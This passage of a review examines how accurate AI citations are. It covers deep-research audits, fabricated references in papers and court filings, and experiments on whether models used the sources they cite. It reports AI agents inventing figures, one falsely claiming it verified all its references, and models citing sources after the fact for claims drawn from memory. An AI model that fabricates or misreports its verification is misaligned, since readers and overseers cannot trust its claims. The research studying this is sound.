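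Audits can disagree sharply about the same product. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave deep research agents 100 detailed assignments and found citation accuracy of 66 percent for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 57 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 5 percent for Perplexity Deep Research. The Perplexity figure is less than a tenth of the one in *DeepTRACE*. The assignments and graders differed, which may explain part of the gap.

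The *DeepTRACE* figures for Perplexity are also hard to reconcile with one another. Perplexity's deep research reports averaged 30 statements and about six citations, so at 58 percent accuracy, three or four citations per report were accurate. Yet Venkit and colleagues found that 97.5 percent of the relevant statements had no support from any listed source. Both findings can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit judged irrelevant to the question.

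An audit's results also depend on how it treats partial support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models, including Claude Opus 5 from summer 2026, could support clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the quotes fully supported 38.9 percent of Claude Opus 5's cited claims, about half of GPT-5.4's 76.3 percent. When partial support also counted, the two models were nearly equal, at 99.5 and 100 percent. Requiring full support makes sense for clinical claims, because the unsupported part could be the dose or the type of patient.

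*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar pattern in biomedical answers from three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4 percent supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it, and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. Citing a wrong paper had no detectable association with whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. This kind of test can miss a weak association, but the result suggests that a bad citation often comes from a mistake in linking a claim to its source, and that the claim itself may be fine.

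The measured failure rate also depends on whether an audit counts individual statements or whole responses. Wu and colleagues audited medical answers in 2025, and *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises their results. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements. Across seven models, they did not fully support between 50 and 90 percent of whole responses. The rate is higher for whole responses because a response fails if even one of its statements is unsupported.

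### Errors made by the model judge

Nearly all of these figures come from models acting as judges, because human judges would cost too much. Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supported a claim. They compared the model's judgements with human ones on 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate agreement. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their model judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

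In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues from the same group at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured such errors in eight model judges. They made a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to quantum computing, and altered about 60 percent of its claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models voted on whether each of 624 citations supported its claim, and a human reviewed every result to decide the correct labels.

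The eight judges rejected about 86 percent of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of the more crudely altered ones. But they also rejected between 18 and 47 percent of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, yet the differences in how well the judges assessed support were small enough to be due to chance.

The effect of these errors on an audit is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the true share of citations that support their claims, *f* the share of good citations that the judge wrongly rejects, and *a* the share of bad citations that it wrongly accepts. The audit then reports

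$$o = s(1-f) + (1-s)a$$

If a judge wrongly rejected 30 percent of good citations and accepted 5 percent of bad ones, GPT-5.4's reported score of 47.7 percent would mean that about 66 percent of its citations were good. A citation that passed would have a 96 percent chance of being good, but one that failed would have only a 62 percent chance of being bad. A reader who uses a model to check citations should therefore open the pages it rejects before discarding the claims.

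These error rates may not carry over to ordinary reports. Leung and colleagues used a single document full of deliberate errors, in which only 18 percent of citations supported their claims, and Onweller and colleagues don't name the model they used as a judge. Still, the result makes it likely that Onweller and colleagues' support scores are too low, and that the true figures for the leading models are somewhat higher than 39 to 77 percent.

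A true claim can also fail a support check. Onweller and colleagues' support score, "Fact Check", treats a true statement that cites the wrong page the same as a false one, because their judge also fails claims that the page never mentions. They nevertheless describe the score as a measure of factual accuracy. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit and colleagues left out the pages they couldn't read, about 15 percent of the total, often because of a paywall, so a statement that relied only on one of those pages would count as unsupported.

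*CompareDR* (2026) has a better audit design because its judge gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. The judge can also answer that there isn't enough material, and it is instructed not to count a failure to obtain a page as a contradiction.

A judge's instructions can also be too lenient. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores citation precision by whether the cited passage supports "some key points" of the statement. Many of the citations that *OpenBioRQ* counts as partial would pass that test, so the same citations may get a high precision score under one set of instructions and a low one under another.

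Onweller and colleagues also cut pages to the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the topic check. Some relevant pages probably failed because the matching passage came later. The cut can't explain the low support scores, since they don't describe one for the support check. If anything, the gap between topic and support scores is wider than it looks.

### Search depth and the number of citations

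Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching leads to better citations. They gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a maximum number of tool calls, which are requests to search the web or open a page, and raised it from 2 to 150. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic, but support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
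| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that models have more difficulty matching facts to sources as the number of sources grows. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests.

The first problem is that they don't say how many citations each percentage represents. With only two tool calls there may have been very few. GPT-5.4's 78.6 percent could be 11 citations out of 14, and Claude's 80.0 percent could be four out of five, so GPT-5.4's steep first drop may start from an unreliable number. But if the three scores in each row of their results count the same citations, GPT-5.4 had at least 98 citations at 10 calls and at least 120 at 150. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 46 to 17 percent in samples of that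 size, unless a few very bad reports supplied most of the citations.

An overly strict judge can't explain the decline by itself either, because if it rejected the same share of good citations at every depth, it would lower all the scores without making them fall. A more serious worry is that the scoring rules may penalise longer reports. Onweller and colleagues compare each claim with one page at a time. If a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so it fails both checks. More searching probably produces more sentences like this. Longer passages may also lower the scores, since each citation then has to support more of the uncited sentences before it. Scoring each sentence against all its cited pages together would show how much of the decline is real.

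An audit of finished reports can't show where a claim lost its support, so Hirsch and colleagues trace errors to the components of an agent. The experiment also covers only two models in one agent. Its results are a good reason to doubt that a longer search makes a report more reliable, but they don't show that readers should prefer quick answers, since a report based on two tool calls may miss most of the evidence.

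Onweller and colleagues conclude from their main audit that models which cite more cite less accurately. GPT-5 Mini, for example, produced 1,272 claims with citations and had the lowest support score of the commercial models. Rao and colleagues also found that models with more links per question tended to have more dead ones. But in *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's deep research mode gave by far the most citations, nearly 200 per report, and was the most accurate. Gemini's gave about five per report and was the least accurate of the deep research modes. In *OpenBioRQ*, DeepSeek-V4 gave the most citations to real papers and had the highest share that supported the claim.

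The number of citations, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to their quality. The length of a source list is even less informative. You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per report but cited only about a third of them in the text.

### One-sided answers and invented content

An answer can have accurate citations and still mislead by leaving out the other side. Venkit and colleagues tested this with 168 debate questions, many of them worded to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. By that standard, 54.7 percent of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, compared with 80.1 percent from Gemini's and 94.8 percent from Copilot's Think Deeper mode. In one debate, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided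 answers to both the pro and con versions of the question.

Many people don't notice that their question is slanted, which is a reason for a system asked why something can't work to do more than list the reasons. Checking the citations won't alert them to the slant, just as it wouldn't reveal unfavourable trials missing from the readmissions answer. Rephrasing the question to favour the opposite side takes little effort and can help them look for what is missing.

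The deep research modes expressed less certainty. At most 20 percent of their answers to the debate questions were both one-sided and worded with the highest confidence, whereas Perplexity's ordinary search used very confident language in over 90 percent of its answers.

Zhang and colleagues studied a broader range of failures in about 1,000 research reports written by agents from 2025. Five language models labelled the failures, and human experts helped refine the labels into 14 types. The most common type, at 19 percent of all failures, was invented content, such as methods or references that sound professional but have no factual basis. Failing to gather enough information accounted for 16 percent, and failing to cross-check important or conflicting facts for 9 percent. Invented content tended to occur alongside poor information gathering, which fits the idea that agents make things up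 to fill gaps.

These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how many reports contained invented content. The experts agreed well with the model that classified the failures, but the published agreement covers only three broad groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation), so the figures for individual types are less certain. Zhang and colleagues call the invented content "strategic", but a reader can't tell from a report's text whether it was.

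The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two examples from the study. One agent claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2 percent a year for 20 years. The data aren't public, so the agent probably made up the figure. Another listed 24 references and said it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research.

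## Fabricated references in published papers, court filings and reports

Those audits measured what AI systems produce before anyone corrects it. A published paper has an author, and usually co-authors, reviewers and an editor, any of whom could have searched for the titles in its reference list. If a fabricated reference is published, either none of them searched for it or someone did and left it in.

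### An estimate from 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) estimated how often fabricated references appear in papers, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

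Their software searched for each title in two large scholarly databases and found 95.1 percent of them. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references, and the software corrected titles it had misread and searched again. It looked up the remaining 1.54 percent in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if Scholar returned a clear match or showed that several papers cited the same title.

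Some of the references that remained were real works that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label any single reference as fabricated. They treated the unmatched share before language models came into wide use as the normal error rate of their method, and counted only the excess. They used a regression, but the idea is roughly

$$\text{fabricated references in a month} \approx N \times (u - u_0)$$

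where *N* is the number of references that month, *u* is the share without a match, and $u_0$ is the share without a match in the earlier period. These are the results for August 2025, the last month in their arXiv data:

| Source of papers | Fabricated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

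An estimated 146,932 references were fabricated in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Because this is an estimate, nobody could list the individual references. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, and that share must have been scaled up from the sample, since 0.27 percent of a month's sampled references is only about 800.

The estimate also assumes that nothing else raised the share of unmatched references after 2022. Slower indexing of new papers, for example, would look the same as fabrication. It is somewhat reassuring that the excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The estimate may also be too low, because the Google Scholar step may accept an invented title as real if several authors copy it.

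Most affected papers have only a few unmatched references, so a spot check of ten references can easily miss them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for papers in which at least half had no match. Recognising an author's name doesn't help much either, because the real researchers named in fabricated references had published 68.8 percent more papers than those named in comparable real references.

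Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in the rejected manuscripts as in the accepted ones. The moderators don't set out to check references, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults. But accepted papers far outnumber rejected ones, so an estimated 78.8 percent of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv still passed moderation.

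Journals did no better with papers first posted on bioRxiv. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to publication and report that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. This figure could be somewhat high, because some of the unmatched references may have cited real but obscure works, and authors had no reason to remove those citations.

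### Why the *Lancet* audit found so many fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues also examined about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. *The Lancet* published their results as a letter in the same month. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), the rate stayed at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and began to climb sharply in mid-2024. It reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

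Those rates are per reference, and one paper can contain several fabricated ones. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

In both audits, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for one month is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

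| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central | Open-access part of PubMed Central |
| Period | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier |
| What they count | Unmatched references in excess of the earlier share | Individual references whose titles appear in none of four databases |
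| Total | 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 over the whole period |

The choice of papers explains only a small part of this difference. In late 2025 Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate was roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, much the same archive, was 27 per 10,000 references a few months earlier, about 20 times higher.

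Most of the gap probably comes from the PubMed identifier, a number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which excluded 23 percent of the total. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so a reference to it can carry one only if the author, an AI system or a publisher's software has attached an invented number or another paper's. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' matching software did this in many cases, and that the audit excluded the most blatant fakes. If a little over 1 percent of the excluded references were fabricated, the two rates for PubMed Central would roughly agree.

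Topaz and colleagues also had to be confident about each reference they counted. Their software compared each reference's title with the record for its identifier, filtered out harmless mismatches, and then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They estimate that 91 percent of the references it flagged were fabricated, but they didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Their total is therefore better evidence that particular papers contain fabricated references, while Zhao and colleagues' total is probably closer to the overall number.

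Neither audit can establish what caused a given fabrication. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated, each fitted to the narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. It also describes two authors who had 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year, with 15 fabricated references among them. Topaz and colleagues consider that pattern consistent with paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts. Fabricated references can also be introduced innocently. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake citation, which several layers of review missed before an editor caught it.

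The counts also can't give an error rate per use of AI. That would require knowing how many references authors took from AI systems, including those they checked and threw out, which don't appear in print. The rise since 2024 could come from more people using AI, new tools that insert citations automatically, or less checking.

### Conference papers checked by hand

In smaller studies, people can check every suspicious reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one title it couldn't match, and the researchers then searched for the cited works themselves. They confirmed what they call hallucinated citations in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, 3.7 percent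 of all papers had at least one.

This definition is broader than fabrication, because Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference if a similar paper existed but at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong. But they looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, so they probably missed others.

Their results also show that a single failed match is weak evidence of fabrication. Only 5 percent of the papers with one flagged reference had a hallucinated citation, compared with 61 percent of those with four flagged references and all ten papers with nine or more.

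In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) applied a stricter test to papers about computing education. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no valid record of the work and some detail was verifiably false. At the field's main symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3 percent of papers. They also found that publishers' records can be wrong. Of 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the ACM, a large computing publisher, 229 were correct in the paper itself.

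Untraceable references are older than ChatGPT. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76 and 0.98 percent of papers each year had an invalid reference, meaning one that the researchers couldn't trace or that had seriously wrong details. For example, a 2022 paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but it isn't in the proceedings. The share of papers with an invalid reference rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. Without the earlier figures, a reader might attribute all of the invalid references to AI.

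Some errors spread by copying. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite a real paper, on a method called AugMix, under the same wrong title. The title probably came from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. Fabricated references can spread in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Finding a title in a search engine therefore no longer shows that the paper exists. A reader needs to find the paper itself, or at least its page at the journal or conference.

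### How researchers say they check references

Xu and colleagues also analysed survey responses from 94 researchers, 41.5 percent of whom admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7 percent said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80 percent had never suspected a fake one. Yet 91.5 percent of all respondents held authors mainly responsible for citation accuracy.

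The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and emails to 300 authors and conference reviewers, so the percentages are rough. People also tend to exaggerate their own diligence, so their true habits are probably worse than their answers suggest. For example, 86.7 percent reported verifying references, which is hard to reconcile with how many paste in entries unchecked.

These researchers skipped a check that usually takes one search when the paper is real. Proving that a paper doesn't exist takes much longer. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references as possible fakes, and 16 research assistants spent about a month reviewing them. More than half were valid. The author who adds a reference can check it most easily, because they already know the paper exists if they have it open.

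### Court filings and a consultancy report

Lawyers have made the same mistake in court filings, whose readers have a strong incentive to check citations. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

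One of those lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and got the answer yes. Models are still a poor substitute for a library index for checking references. When Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on whether they could judge if references were valid, their average accuracy was only 38 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The fine didn't end the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI fabrications, and it held several hundred by the end of 2025. It can include only cases in which someone noticed the fabrication and a court wrote about it, so its growth partly reflects closer attention from judges and opposing lawyers. Large firms are affected too. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that AI hallucinations had created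 errors in a court filing.

A consultancy report usually has no opponent looking for mistakes. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government, after an academic pointed out references to works that don't exist. A corrected version removed those references and disclosed the use of a language model, but kept the same recommendations. This could mean that the analysis never depended on the references, which raises the question of why the report included them.

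### Retractions and bans

At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers. In a commentary published with the audit and quoted by Retraction Watch, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend heavily on the fabricated references, and correct it otherwise. He points out that 91 percent of the affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably honest mistakes.

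Topaz's distinction seems right, but his audit doesn't measure how many papers fall on each side of it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised it for not separating references that matter to a paper's findings from those that don't. An experiment can be sound even if the introduction cites a study that doesn't exist. A review article depends almost entirely on its sources, so it is worrying that reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other types of paper.

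Publishers' current rules leave room for judgement. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if those references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously damage the paper's integrity. PLOS doesn't automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

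In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists the examples given: hallucinated references, an AI system's comments left in the text, and placeholder data that nobody replaced. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Tay also notes that Dietterich announced the rule in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

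Dietterich argues that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Withholding trust is sensible because a reader can't tell what else the authors failed to check, though the rest of the paper may still be correct. Sakai and colleagues advise against immediate penalties because authors may have copied a bad entry from a search engine or reference manager.

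The ban may also be hard to enforce, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv was receiving more than 3,000 fabricated references a month in 2025, and the work of Xu and colleagues' 16 assistants suggests that proving even a fraction of them fabricated would take a long time.

None of these audits covers papers submitted after the announcement, so they can't show whether the threat of a ban has changed what authors do. The threat gives authors a reason to confirm that each work exists, but much less reason to read it. Hosseini calls real references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete a "bigger and more important problem", and Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims they don't contain is more common than inventing papers. Both large audits would count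 such references as valid.

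## Experiments on retrieval: where citation errors arise and whether the source was used

Researchers have run experiments inside the systems that produce bad citations to find out how the errors arise. Some experiments trace errors to the component that caused them, and others test whether the model used the cited source at all.

### Tracing errors through a research agent

Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source deep research agents, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which held the top three open-source places on a benchmark for such systems. They compared what each component wrote with what it had received, not with the original web pages, so a component that accurately repeats someone else's mistake passes. The test for a single sentence assigns their four error labels in four steps:

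1. A model judge copies out every passage in the component's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. The judge sets aside passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is *uncited output*.
4. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

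In one real case of insufficient citations, a component wrote that a $1 billion investment by PwC was about 0.5 percent of the firm's annual fee income. It cited a press release that reported the investment but not the percentage. The percentage came from other documents that the component had read but didn't cite.

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per component on each of 20 research questions. This is the share of sentences with a mistake for the main components:

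| What the component does | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarises one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarises several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writes research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafts the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Leads and finishes the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Most components that handle one page at a time are accurate, but errors become more common when a component combines pages. The strength of the model matters too. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and its page summaries are much worse than MS-Agent's. But MS-Agent uses its weakest model to summarize pages, and that model still makes the fewest mistakes, so the task itself seems to explain a good part of the difference in accuracy between components.

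To trace an error in the final report, the software first tests the lead agent's own work. If that passes, the software tests the component that supplied the supporting passages, and continues backward until something fails. The trace stopped at the lead agent for 84.7 percent of the final errors in AI-Q, 52.6 percent in MS-Agent and 100 percent in TrajectoryKit.

These figures probably overstate how many errors began with the lead agent. The search works backwards and stops at the first failure, so if a sentence was already wrong in the notes and then lost its citation, the error counts only against the lead agent. An error also counts against the lead agent when it uses an uncited line that another component passed to it. The 84.7 percent is better read as the share of errors that the lead agent made or could have stopped.

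The kinds of error also differed. About 70 percent of the errors traced to AI-Q's lead agent were citation faults, so the claims themselves followed from its inputs. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the final errors were hallucinations, often a precise, made-up statistic attached to a real source. This is worse for readers, because an invented figure with a working link looks more credible than a true claim without one.

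Hirsch and colleagues compared the software's labels with human labels on 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the two matched 76 percent of the time. At that level of agreement, the large gaps between components are believable, but the exact share of each kind of error is unreliable.

They then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One added an instruction telling the lead agent not to use information without citations. The other gave the lead agent exact excerpts from the cited pages instead of the error-prone research notes. Citation recall rose by about five percentage points with either change, from 64.5 percent to 69.6 and 69.7 percent, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. The reports' quality score barely changed. Citation precision also rose with the excerpts, from 87.6 to 94.1 percent, which is somewhat stronger evidence that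 they helped.

### Removing or altering the source

A model that answered from memory would pass all four steps if one of its inputs happened to agree with the answer. Researchers test for this kind of post-rationalization by changing the sources and asking the question again.

The simplest change is to remove a source. *ProvenAI* (2026) defines a source's influence by whether removing it changes the answer or the citations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removes news articles one at a time from an AI forecaster's input. Because a model may word its answer differently each time, the paper also reruns the unchanged prompts to measure this variation. If removing a source changes the answer by more than that, the source had some influence. If the answer stays the same, the source may still have mattered, because the model could have found the same fact in another document or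 relied on memory.

Altering the source shows more clearly whether the model used it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) pick a date or number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false value in every passage, and ask the question again. For example, if a passage gave 2019 as the year a region adopted the readmissions programme, they might change it to 1989. A model that now answers 1989 took the date from the passages, while one that still answers 2019 took it from memory.

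Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of claims with a clear result came from the model's memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest, perhaps because larger models memorize more. The experiment didn't cover the much larger models in commercial products, so the trend may not extend to them.

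The share also depends on how implausible the false value is. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5 percent when the date was shifted by two to five years and 17.6 percent when it was shifted by 120 to 200 years. So the test partly measures whether a model uses its sources and partly whether it rejects implausible ones. An early version of the experiment altered the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

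In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from a citation whether the claim came from memory or from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also report that an automatic support checker couldn't distinguish the two kinds of claim. They attribute this to post-rationalization, but that doesn't fit their experiment, because they had removed the remembered value from every passage. The checker failed to detect that the claim and the passage gave different values, which a person who opened the page could have noticed.

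One study compared ten ways of detecting claims that a model made from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. Removing passages worked poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best methods compared how the model predicts the disputed word with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Even with the best detector, more than half of the flagged claims had come from the passages, because it detects facts the model could have produced from memory, and models often take such facts from the passages anyway.

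### Planting words in the wrong source

If a model cites a source because of its content, adding a few stray words to a different source shouldn't move the citation there. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to other documents, and asked again. When the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited a random document with the phrase added 12 percent of the time, and a relevant document it hadn't cited before 57 percent of the time.

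They summarise this as up to 57 percent of citations being post-rationalized, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57 percent is how often the model cited one kind of doctored document. The citations it gave before anyone doctored the documents may have been faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a control in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

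The citation moved to the doctored passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. The control matters most for documents that the model already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a document counts, the doctored version appears to succeed 79 to 90 percent of the time, but the figure is 100 percent without the planted words because the researcher chose documents that the answer already cited. The corresponding figure from Wallat and colleagues, 55 percent, has no such control, so it is hard to interpret.

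Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None moved its citations detectably less often than the original model, and one moved them more often on the web questions (5.9 against 2.9 percent). The study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points, and the agents had to work from fixed passages instead of searching. Still, this result is to be expected, because an agent gets the full reward for a correct answer even if its citation is wrong.

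Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of the test. The planted words really are in the document, so a model that cites it may only be following its instruction to answer from the passages. That is fair in some cases, but "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify the part or the film, so the citation seems to have depended more on the wording than on the meaning.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to add a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive signals, which suggests that the decision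 to cite can be made in parallel with answering, without depending on it.

Strengthening the identified signals restored more than 90 percent of missing citations on these questions. On harder questions that needed several documents, the same method raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. The study covers one model and mainly examines whether it cited sources at all, so larger systems may select their sources more carefully.

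### Exact passages and quotations

Developers can make citations easier to check by having the system return the exact passage behind each claim. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested three ways of doing this. In the simplest, they prompted the model to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. In another, software restricted the model's choice of words during quotations so that it could quote only text from the document. In the third, the model quoted freely and software then replaced each quotation with the closest passage in the document.

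On one set of general-knowledge questions, replacing the quotations raised Qwen3-8B's score for finding the right passage from 12.8 to 61.9 out of 100, while restricting the words it could use raised the score to 55.1. But on biomedical questions, Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 28.8 to about 21 with either method. Guaranteeing that a quotation is real doesn't help if the quotation comes from the wrong part of the document.

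A baseline system that wrote its answer first and then looked for matching passages scored 75.1 on the general-knowledge questions, higher than any of the new methods. It picked the passages after writing, so a high score is not evidence that a system used the passages it cites.

Quotation-first designs reverse the order by selecting passages and then writing only from those. Wallat and colleagues mention one such design, *Attribute First, Then Generate* by Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), but the model they tested, Command R+, chooses only whole documents before it writes. A quotation chosen first can influence the sentence written from it. However, a model could still choose a quotation to suit an answer it already remembers. Altering the quotation before the model writes would test for this.

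The AI-Q experiment is close to this design because the lead agent received exact excerpts before writing. But 3.8 percent of AI-Q's excerpts and 6.4 percent of MS-Agent's had lost necessary context. An exact quotation may also support only part of a claim, as many of the clinical quotations in *Verifiable by Construction* did.

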